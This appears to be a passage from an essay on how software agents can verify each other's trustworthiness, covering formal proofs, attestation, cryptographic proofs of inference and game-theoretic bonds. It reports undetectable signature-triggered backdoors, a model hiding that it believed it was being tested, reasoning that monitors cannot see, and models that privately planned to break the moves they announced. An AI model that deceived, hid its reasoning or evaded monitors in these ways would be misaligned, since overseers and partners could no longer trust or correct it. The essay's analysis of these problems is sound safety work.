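A quick method tracks the range of each quantity. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to show whether the network honours every deal, because it combines the lowest value of *h*₁ with the highest value of *h*₂, although both depend on the same *x*. An exact method treats the cases *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₂ > 0 separately. If *x* is at most 1/2, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = 0.5 + *x*. If *x* is larger, *y* = 1.5 − *x*. In both cases *y* is at least 0.5, so the network honours every deal.

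Each ReLU unit in a neural network can double the number of cases a verifier must check. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks with these units is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their tool, Reluplex, still proved several properties of networks that give advice on avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly to check whether any sufficiently small change to one particular picture would change its label.

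Language models are far larger still. A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to write "this reply is honest" as a condition on the network's outputs, so even a much faster verifier would have no formula to verify.

### The argument that verification is impossible

There is a plausible case that no agent can ever verify that another is trustworthy. It has four premises:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property.
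2. Learned models are too large and irregular for anyone to prove much about them.
3. A seller can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find.
4. A proof concerns a model of the world, and the real world may differ from it.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no checker can always tell whether a program has a given property of behavior, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever resell a file. For any program P that has no access to the file, we could write a new program that runs P and then resells the file. The new program resells the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

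But Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A checker that may also answer "not proved" can still prove some programs correct, including the refund program above. A buyer can refuse to deal with programs that get the answer "not proved", but will then turn away some honest sellers whose programs are hard to analyse.

The premise about size is largely true of present language models. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a general AI would stay close to its initial goal, except a fictitious one that needed infeasible amounts of computation. Computers now check proofs of many millions of lines, so length alone is not the obstacle. Ordinary software has parts with separate jobs, so an engineer can prove something about each part and combine the results. Nobody has found a way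 to divide a large language model like this. But this prevents verification only if the model controls everything the buyer cares about, which the seller can avoid.

The backdoor premise comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. Their basic construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest developer adds a step that checks the input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the model gives whatever answer the developer wants, and otherwise the model behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so running more tests would not help. Someone who read the program would notice the extra step. But for one training method, Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor that even someone with the weights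 and training data could not detect efficiently, given a standard assumption in cryptography.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who tests a finished model from an untrusted developer, but much less so if the buyer can restrict the inputs. A signature takes up hundreds of bits, so it can't fit in a small input. If the model's only input is a price level from 1 to 1,000 and nothing else affects its answer, a tester can try all thousand. The seller can also make the critical decision with ordinary code and prove that the code follows the rules on every input, including inputs that contain signatures.

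The size of the gap between model and world depends on the clause. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about the outcomes of those outputs. "The program never sends the file to a second address" concerns only outputs, so proving it requires little beyond a correct description of the computer. Proving "No competitor benefits from the data" would require a model of the whole market. Many useful promises between software agents concern only outputs.

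### Letting the seller supply the proof

The impossibility argument imagines a buyer examining a program that somebody else has already finished. But a seller that wants the buyer's business can choose a checkable design and send a proof with it, as a DupocBot could. George Necula worked out a way of doing this in 1997, called proof-carrying code:

1. The buyer publishes the rules that a program must obey.
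2. The seller writes a program and finds a proof that it obeys them.
3. The buyer's own software derives from the program a formula that is true only if the program obeys the rules.
4. The buyer's proof checker confirms that the seller's proof establishes this formula.

Since the buyer derives the formula to be proved itself, the seller cannot substitute a proof of something easier. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches the altered program and the buyer rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the rules. One early use was for small programs that users add to an operating system to sort network traffic.

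Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a checker rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, since it concerns deciding whether a program has a property, and the buyer only has to check a proof that it does.

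Once proofs are easy to produce, failing to supply one becomes evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 60 of 100 sellers are honest. In the small deal, where relying on a seller is worthwhile if the chance of honesty exceeds 1/3, a buyer would trade with any of them. If 50 of the honest sellers start supplying proofs, only 10 of the other 50, or 20%, are honest, so the buyer now refuses everyone without a proof. The remaining honest sellers have to supply proofs or lose the business. This is good for buyers, but it excludes any seller that has no proof because its honesty depends on a language model's judgement.

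### The software proofs of 2026

Until recently, writing the proof cost too much for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run part of a library on one input after another and look for crashes. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that software turned these tests into specifications, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

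EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the tested parts of each library exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. The proofs total about 180 million lines, which no one will ever read or needs to read. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

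A program that never crashes can still give a wrong answer or send a file to a competitor. The proofs are relevant to trust mainly because memory errors often let an outsider take over a program, and then none of its other guarantees can be relied on. RISC-V is also much less common than x86. Eight days after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering an entire Linux process on a 64-bit x86 chip. Both projects proved properties of compiled machine code, so a buyer does not have to trust the compiler.

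A verified program can still fail because of the software beneath it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a researcher fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib. The 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. An attacker can exploit a bug in the runtime even when the program's own code is verified.

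The text that a proof is about may also differ from the program that runs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy 4,071 functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean. The agents proved theorems about the copies, not about CPython. They therefore tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed it. If a copy matches the original on 30,000 inputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the rate of disagreement for similar inputs. The theorems cover every input to the copy, but they are evidence about CPython only to the extent that the testing and review show that the copy matches it.

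Finally, the buyer has to know which statement the proof establishes. Agents at Anthropic wrote a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a separate program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics. No similar library of agreed statements exists for the conduct of agents. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the methods but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Cody Gunton reviewed an announced verification of core components of a system that proves cryptographically that programs ran correctly. The work had established strong security properties for certain parts, but Gunton also reported known limitations and newly discovered gaps. An agent told only that the system was "verified" would not know which properties had been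 proved or what the limitations and gaps were.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of powerful AI systems to give guarantees to society, not just to a trading partner. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, requires a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how the system's actions lead to effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, although bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins.

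Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI. They propose hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it complies with the rules. They expect the powerful programs people deploy this way will "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models are too messy. Neural networks would instead discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs.

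Goertzel objects that a proof based on present physics may lose its relevance when physics next changes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely reliable in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that quantum gravity, for example, makes no difference there. That seems right, but they also concede that perfect physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws.

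The more serious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. One reply is that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1% per step, a system with a perfect proof is safe for 50 steps with probability at least 95%, but for 1,000 steps the guarantee falls to 37%. Including the model's error therefore keeps the guarantee accurate but doesn't make it strong. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, since an AI might plan well with a model that no person could inspect and no verifier could use. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

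Events since then have partly supported both sides. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the two hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof, and predicted that AI would soon make them routine. The 2026 software proofs suggest they were right. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models, which is where the critics had said the difficulty lay. They were responding to a dispute that began when Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, reported that an AI model had formalised some of the company's code and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, and others dismissed the exercise. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows whether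 the code is correct.

Two agents that exchange files and payments can avoid most of the modelling problem by limiting their promises to their programs' outputs, but an agent that manages a factory or gives medical advice cannot.

### Reading a model's internals

If nobody can prove that a language model is honest, a partner might still look inside it for signs of dishonesty, using methods from a field called interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, which had proved difficult, and toward tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. A Google DeepMind team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes are a setback for proving things about models, because a full explanation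 would have been the natural starting point for a proof.

The newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Both models are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output, which weakens any evidence from tests. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

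Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The alternative, reading what a model writes, may be becoming less effective, since Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

An imperfect monitor can still help a buyer. Suppose one seller in ten plans to cheat, and a monitor flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of the honest sellers. Out of 1,000 sellers, 20 cheats and 855 honest ones pass. A seller that passes is then honest with probability 97.7% instead of 90%, and the buyer can risk almost 43 times its possible gain instead of 9 times. These figures assume sellers have not trained their models to evade the monitor. The seller would also have to let the buyer, or someone both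 trust, observe the model while it runs.

### Proving the program around the model

Many of the guarantees a partner needs do not depend on the model being honest. For example, a purchasing agent might use a language model to propose payments and a short program to decide whether to make them. The program pays only suppliers on an approved list, and never more than $100 at a time or $500 in a day. An engineer can prove that at most $500 leaves the account each day, whatever text the model produces. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it still holds if the model has a backdoor or obeys hostile instructions in a message. It does assume that the model has no other way to reach the account and cannot change the program.

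A proof about the short program limits the damage the model can do but does not ensure that the model chooses well. The model could spend $500 on worthless goods every day without breaking a rule. It could also reveal confidential prices in an email, because a short program cannot recognise every sentence that gives a secret away. Restricting messages to a fixed form with a few numbers would help, but the agents would lose the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

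Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a less restrictive arrangement, in which the model must prove that each action it proposes is safe and the short program only has to check the proof before acting. For example, a model could propose an unusual contract and prove that the buyer loses no more than $100 whatever the supplier does. This allows many actions that a fixed list of rules would forbid, but again it works only where someone can state formally what "safe" means.

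It is easier to prove that an agent will refrain from something than that it will do something well. For example, one of the two banks that would benefit from sharing fraud patterns could run a short program that provably sends the other a file of patterns every hour, but no proof about the program can show that these are the bank's best patterns. A better design would have the program send the same file that the bank uses for its own fraud alerts, so that filling the file with stale patterns would weaken the bank's own defences. Instead of judging the quality of the patterns, the other bank would then only need to verify which file the program reads, and a proof can establish this. But the proof cannot establish that the bank's alerts actually run on this program rather than on another one with a better file.

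## Showing that the inspected program is the one running

A bank can send another bank a program with a correct proof and then run a different one. The receiving bank can detect the switch from the messages it gets only if the two programs behave differently. Users of hosted language models already have this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and that users cannot reliably tell from output alone which model produced it. Outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

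Participants in one online discussion of how AIs could see each other's source code treated which program an agent is running as an ordinary factual question. An agent could connect an instrument to its partner's processor, copy the memory and reconstruct the program. But few owners would let a stranger connect instruments to their hardware, and the inspected machine might not be the one that acts.

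Another suggestion was to run the claimed program in isolation and compare its replies with the partner's real ones. A dishonest agent could pass this test by running the honest program internally and forwarding its replies. One participant hoped that the extra work would cause a noticeable delay. But if the honest program takes 100 milliseconds and the extra work adds 5, a processor that is 5% faster would hide the delay.

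In all these schemes, the partner's owner controls everything the agent observes. Practical methods need evidence that the owner cannot easily fake, such as a signature made with a secret key stored in a chip or a mathematical proof about the output.

### Remote attestation

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Suppose Bank A wants to know what Bank B is running in such an area.

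1. As B's program loads, the chip computes its hash, a fingerprint of perhaps 256 bits. Any change to the program changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different program with the same one.
2. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside the protected area.
3. A sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash, A's random number and the program's public key. It signs with a secret key that the chip maker has certified.
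5. A checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hash with that of the program it inspected.

Without the random number, B could replay a report from last month. The program signs later messages with a private key that is lost if B replaces the program, so A can check them with the matching public key instead of requesting a new report each time.

Comparing hashes is as strict as CliqueBot's comparison of texts. Compiling the same source code with a different compiler usually changes the hash, so A must be able to build exactly the same program itself. The hash also covers only what the chip measured. If the program later loads a model's weights or a new prompt, A learns nothing about them unless the program hashes and reports them too.

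A has to trust the chip maker to protect its keys and to have designed the chip correctly, and it has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. It also relies on the program being secure, since an outsider who exploits a bug can take over the program without changing the reported hash.

A valid report may not come from the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The protocol checks which software is running but not where. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

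### Attacks on secure hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks within about two months. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the current type. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple. The attacker must control the operating system and place a small device between a memory module and its slot, which takes about three minutes. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. With such a key, a machine's owner can sign a report for one program while running another with no protection. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor's attestation.

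Two more attacks followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that they used to forge reports on Intel's system. It makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner cannot tell that the latest entry is missing. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that lets whoever controls the software that manages an AMD server's virtual machines forge valid reports without such a device.

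Intel and AMD issued advisories about the 2025 attacks but said their products don't protect against attacks that require physical access. SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix for TEE.fail. Intel suggests instead that owners use certificates to show which machines they control, from which others can infer how well the machines are guarded. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are in a different product line from the server processors that researchers attacked.

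The makers' position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the cloud company guards the building and would lose customers by attacking them. It is much less reassuring between two agents, because the person with access to Bank B's machine works for Bank B. Bank A should therefore insist that the program run at a site neither bank controls, and check the certificate for that site. Bank A would still have to trust the company that runs the site and manages the virtual machines.

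The size of the deal matters too. Suppose extracting a key costs an owner $5,000 in equipment and labour. At a gain of $2 per forged report, the owner would have to forge 2,500 reports to recover that money, but a single deal worth $100,000 would justify the expense. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan from a British government research funder, similarly recommends secure hardware for lower-stakes dealings between agents. For higher stakes it recommends cryptography, if the computation is light or the parties can tolerate the overhead.

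### Proving which model produced an output

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip or a building. Usually, B proves that an output *y* equals *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the model's calculation, *W* its weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed used to choose among likely words. The seed should come from A or a neutral source, because if B could choose it, B could try different seeds until the model produced a favorable output.

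B first commits to the weights. It divides them into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single short value, the commitment, remains. Changing any weight changes the commitment. B can later reveal selected parts of the data and show that they match it.

B then has to convince A that the calculation is correct without A repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets A check such a sum with very little arithmetic. Suppose B claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2 + *x* + 3*xy* adds up to 13 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

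1. B sends the line *g*(*x*) = 4 + 5*x*, which should equal *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1). A checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 9 = 13.
2. A picks a random value for *x*, say 7. Since *g*(7) = 39, B must now show that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 39. It sends *h*(*y*) = 9 + 21*y*, and A checks that 9 + 30 = 39.
3. A picks a random value for *y*, say 5, and checks a single value of the function: *f*(7, 5) = 114, which equals *h*(5).

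If B had claimed a total of 14, it would have had to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines share at most one point, so A's random number almost certainly leaves B with another false claim, which the last check exposes. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime and choose the random number from a large set, around 2¹²⁴ values in one recent system. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A gets the value for the last check from B's commitment. For steps that are not sums, B proves that each input appears with its output in an agreed table.

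In a zero-knowledge proof, B also masks the values it sends, so A learns only that the statement is true. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover without this masking and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. The prover is meant for models whose weights are already public.

The proofs require exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded numbers, so the result can change with the order of the additions. Solberg therefore converts each model to a version that uses only whole numbers. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the converted version's first choice of next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of their originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A partner that relies on such proofs should test the converted version, because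 B will run that version.

The table shows how much proving has improved since zkLLM, a 2024 system. The zkLLM and Attestable figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026). The company itself reported the Attestable figure. The systems ran on different chips and at different security levels, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens per second | Size of proof |
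|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | about 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 5–8 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion active per token | 110 | 19 MB |

In November 2025, *DiFR* cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof of about 13 minutes for every token. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once, and Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), for 6.4 cents. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model. For Anthropic's FlashProve, Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 times per processor, rising to 94 under the heaviest load tested.

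The systems also prove different things. Solberg's proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the random choices and the point where the reply stops. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's first choice after a given text, and does not check random sampling. A reply that B had cut short would therefore pass as complete. FlashProve does hide the weights. Its designers proved the protocol's security in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

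Companies would rather not convert their models at all. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) works on proofs for models exactly as companies serve them, including models with secret prompts. The timings so far are mostly for small models, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing secret remains open.

### Cheaper checks

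A partner that has its own copy of the model needs much less to check what is running. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the service records compact fingerprints of the model's internal values as it runs. The checker repeats the computation and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. In their tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms, on several types of hardware. This is strong evidence that it catches the changes a service would usually make to save money, but weaker evidence that it would catch an owner who searches for a harmful change small enough to fall within the tolerance.

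Another approach is to commit to every internal value but reveal only a sample. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof. Sampling gives less certainty than a complete proof, however. If B falsified 1% of the places a check might examine, 300 independent checks would catch it 95% of the time, but if B falsified only one place in a million, they would almost always miss it.

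Partners that deal often could require complete proofs for only a random sample of outputs. Suppose a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the output, B commits to each output when sending it, and A later demands proofs for a random 2% of them. B's average computation per output then doubles. If B cheats 100 times, A has an 87% chance of catching it at least once. If B cheats only once, on the largest deal of the year, the chance is 2%, so A should always demand a proof for the largest deals.

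### A shared inspector

Attestation is most useful when the partner can read the program behind the hash, but many owners would refuse to allow this. A proposal from another online discussion avoids the problem with a watchdog program. Both agents can read the watchdog's code, but the only part of its working memory they can read is where it publishes results. Each agent gives the watchdog live access to its own code and goals. The watchdog looks for forbidden patterns from an agreed list and publishes either a warning or a notice that the agent is currently following the rules.

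An agent might try to overload the watchdog by padding its own code with useless comments. The watchdog would then publish that it lacked the resources to finish. The agents could agree to lend the watchdog more computing power, or the agent with the padded code could remove the padding or lose its partner's trust.

Each yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit about the inspected agent, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the agents need to fix the list of questions in advance. A more serious weakness is that the watchdog reads whatever each agent gives it, which may not be what that agent runs. The agents could solve this by running on the same attested machine as the watchdog, but the check would again depend on trusting the hardware. A list of forbidden patterns is also little use for judging a language model.

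*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the neutral party. In its simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the input format (two whole numbers) and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". The model must keep nothing after answering, and information must enter and leave only as agreed. In a thought experiment, the model is built into a chip, which the parties X-ray, compare with its blueprints, enclose in a metal cage that blocks signals, and switch off after each use.

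Such a model could answer questions that a pattern list could not, such as whether a partner's confidential instructions permit it to undercut the agreement. Shumailov and colleagues also suggest using a public model to provide assurances about a private one. Unlike the watchdog, their model keeps no information between uses, so it cannot accumulate secrets, but it also cannot detect gradual changes.

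They acknowledge that the proposal's guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can write "judge this fairly" as a mathematical function. If the neutral model is public, a dishonest agent can test inputs on its own copy until it finds one that produces the verdict it wants. Restricting the output to two words limits what the model can leak but does not prevent a wrong answer. The proposal also depends on hardware, and in 2025 the GPUs available for it had no built-in way to guarantee that the model retained no information.

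### The two banks

Suppose Bank B promises to run an agreed 32-billion-parameter model every hour on up to 4,096 tokens of recent payment records, and to send Bank A a file of the fraud patterns the model finds. Both banks have tested the model, and Bank A wants to verify that each file came from it.

With attestation, B runs the model in a protected environment at a cloud company's site, and the program signs each file. This adds little to the cost of running the model.

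At Sable's price, cryptographic proofs cost B about $1.54 a day, or $560 a year. A downloads about 141 MB of proofs an hour and spends 19 seconds checking them on one processor core. But the proofs would reveal some information about the customers' records, so the banks would need a zero-knowledge version that also hides the input. If the model were B's own secret, Solberg's estimate implies that hourly proofs without masking would leak its weights in about 2.3 years.

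With a shared inspector, a program that both banks have read would compare the file B sends with the file B's own fraud alerts use, then publish "same" or "different". The other two methods do not show whether the two files match unless the banks include the alert system in the attested program or the proof.

| Method | What A learns | Added cost | What A must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An attested copy of the agreed program signed the file | Very little | The chip maker, the site and the software inside |
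| Cryptographic proof | The agreed model produces this file from the committed input | About 40–50 times the computation | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Shared inspector | The file matches the one B showed the inspector | A simple comparison, or another model run if it requires judgement | The inspector, its hardware, and that B showed it the real alert system |

In all three cases, B could feed in old or incomplete records. The inspected program would find the patterns in them, and the proof or signature would still be valid. The banks would need someone else, such as the payment network, to sign the records so that the program could reject old or incomplete sets.

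### What the weights do not reveal

A hash identifies a model without describing its behaviour. Its main use is in attestation, which lets A apply the results of tests on one copy of a model to B's copy. If B updates the model, the hash changes, and A has to decide whether the old results still apply.

A matching hash doesn't protect against a backdoor that the tests missed. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover private instructions, extra tools or a memory of earlier deals, any of which can change how the same model behaves. A useful report would therefore have to include the prompt, the tools and the code that connects them. Even with such a report, A would still need tests, or proofs about the parts simple enough to prove, to be assured of how the program behaves.

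### Other copies

Proving that one program is running does not rule out others. Bank B could run the agreed model in a perfectly attested environment and keep a better one elsewhere for its own alerts.

One suggestion in the discussion of source code was to leave B no spare computing power. If B's machine can do 100 units of work per second and the inspected program needs 60, A could demand that the machine use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Others objected that B might hide its machine's full speed or know a faster way to run the program. B could also rent a second machine within minutes, so the method could work only if somebody could count all of B's hardware.

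Another suggestion was for the two agents to build a successor together in a neutral place where both could watch, and have it act for both of them. Critics replied that either agent could secretly build a second successor or carry on acting for itself. Supporters thought a successor with the resources of both would outcompete the originals. That would depend on how much of its resources each agent handed over.

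A more practical solution is to give the attested copy exclusive control of whatever matters in the deal. For example, if the program creates a payment account's only key inside the protected environment, no other copy can spend the money. A buyer can also encrypt its data so that only the attested program can read it, which keeps the data from B's other programs unless the attested one passes it on. Within these limits, the agents come close to satisfying open-source game theory's assumption that the code each one reads is the code that acts.

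This does not work for things the partner already has. Bank B holds its own payment records and can use any machine to run a better model on them, so Bank A needs some other reason to expect Bank B to share its best patterns.

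## Contracts, bonds and repeated dealing

Bank A may never learn enough about Bank B's agent to trust it, but it can change the deal so that less depends on the agent's character. It can limit what the agent can do, or make sending good patterns more rewarding than holding them back. A promise alone does neither of these things. In *When Agents Lie*, language models wrote a private plan in each round of a game, publicly announced a move and then acted. In the games with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90% of the moves that broke their announcements.

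### Bonds

A bond is money that an agent deposits with a third party and loses if it breaks the agreement. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma deposit a bond *B*, and an arbiter who detects a defection with probability *q* takes the defector's bond. Against a cooperator, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *qB* by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −1 by cooperating and −*qB* by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when

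*qB* > 1.

If the arbiter catches half of all defections, the bond must exceed 2. With a bond of 3, for example, defecting earns on average 1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

Arbiters also make mistakes. If the arbiter takes an honest player's bond with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*B* > 1. With *q* = 1/2 and *f* = 1/10, the bond must be greater than 2.5, and an honest player loses at least 0.25 on average. Paying the forfeited bond to the injured partner compensates for the loss, but also gives every player a reason to accuse an honest partner.

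Bonds become expensive when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose a data seller could make $50,000 by secretly reselling a file, with a 5% chance of being caught. To deter this, the bond must be more than $1 million. If the seller could otherwise earn 5% a year on that money, locking it up for a year costs $50,000, as much as the resale would bring in. An honest seller would have to add this cost to its price.

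### Repeated dealing

Future business can do the work of a bond without a deposit. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, which combines the chance of another round with the player's patience. Cooperating throughout earns

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

while defecting now earns 3 and then nothing. Cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least 1/3.

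The players must not know which round will be the last. If they know it is round 10, both will defect in round 10, because they have no future business to lose. Since both will defect in round 10 anyway, they also lose no future business by defecting in round 9, and the same reasoning continues back to round 1.

The threat of permanent defection also makes errors damaging. If δ is 0.9, a cooperative relationship is worth 20, but only about 13.8 if each round has a 5% chance that a lost file looks like a defection and ends the cooperation. The players could instead punish a defection with a single round of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. A defector would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round, so δ would have to be at least 1/2 to deter defection. This milder punishment therefore works only if players care more about the future than they would need to under the threat of permanent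 defection.

A player will cheat on a single large order if the gain exceeds the value of future cooperation, which is 2δ/(1 − δ), or 8 when δ is 0.8. A bond for that order could cover the difference. If δ is only 0.2, future cooperation is worth 0.5, which is too little to secure cooperation by itself but halves the bond that the players need. None of this deters an owner who can delete the agent and return under a new name.

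### Mediators and payments between players

A mediator chooses moves for any players who delegate to it. Suppose it publishes this rule: if both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. The table shows player A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A cooperates directly | −1 | 2 | −1 |
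| A defects directly | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In every column, delegating gives A at least as much as either alternative. Delegating is therefore safe even if B habitually defects, because the mediator defects for A unless B has delegated too. The mediator's rule resembles CliqueBot's, except that neither player has to read the other's code. But if both players defect without delegating, neither gains by being the first to delegate, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

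The players could also sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that cooperator 2. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would earn 1 instead of −1. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the dominant strategy. The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not follow if each player can only promise payments on its own.

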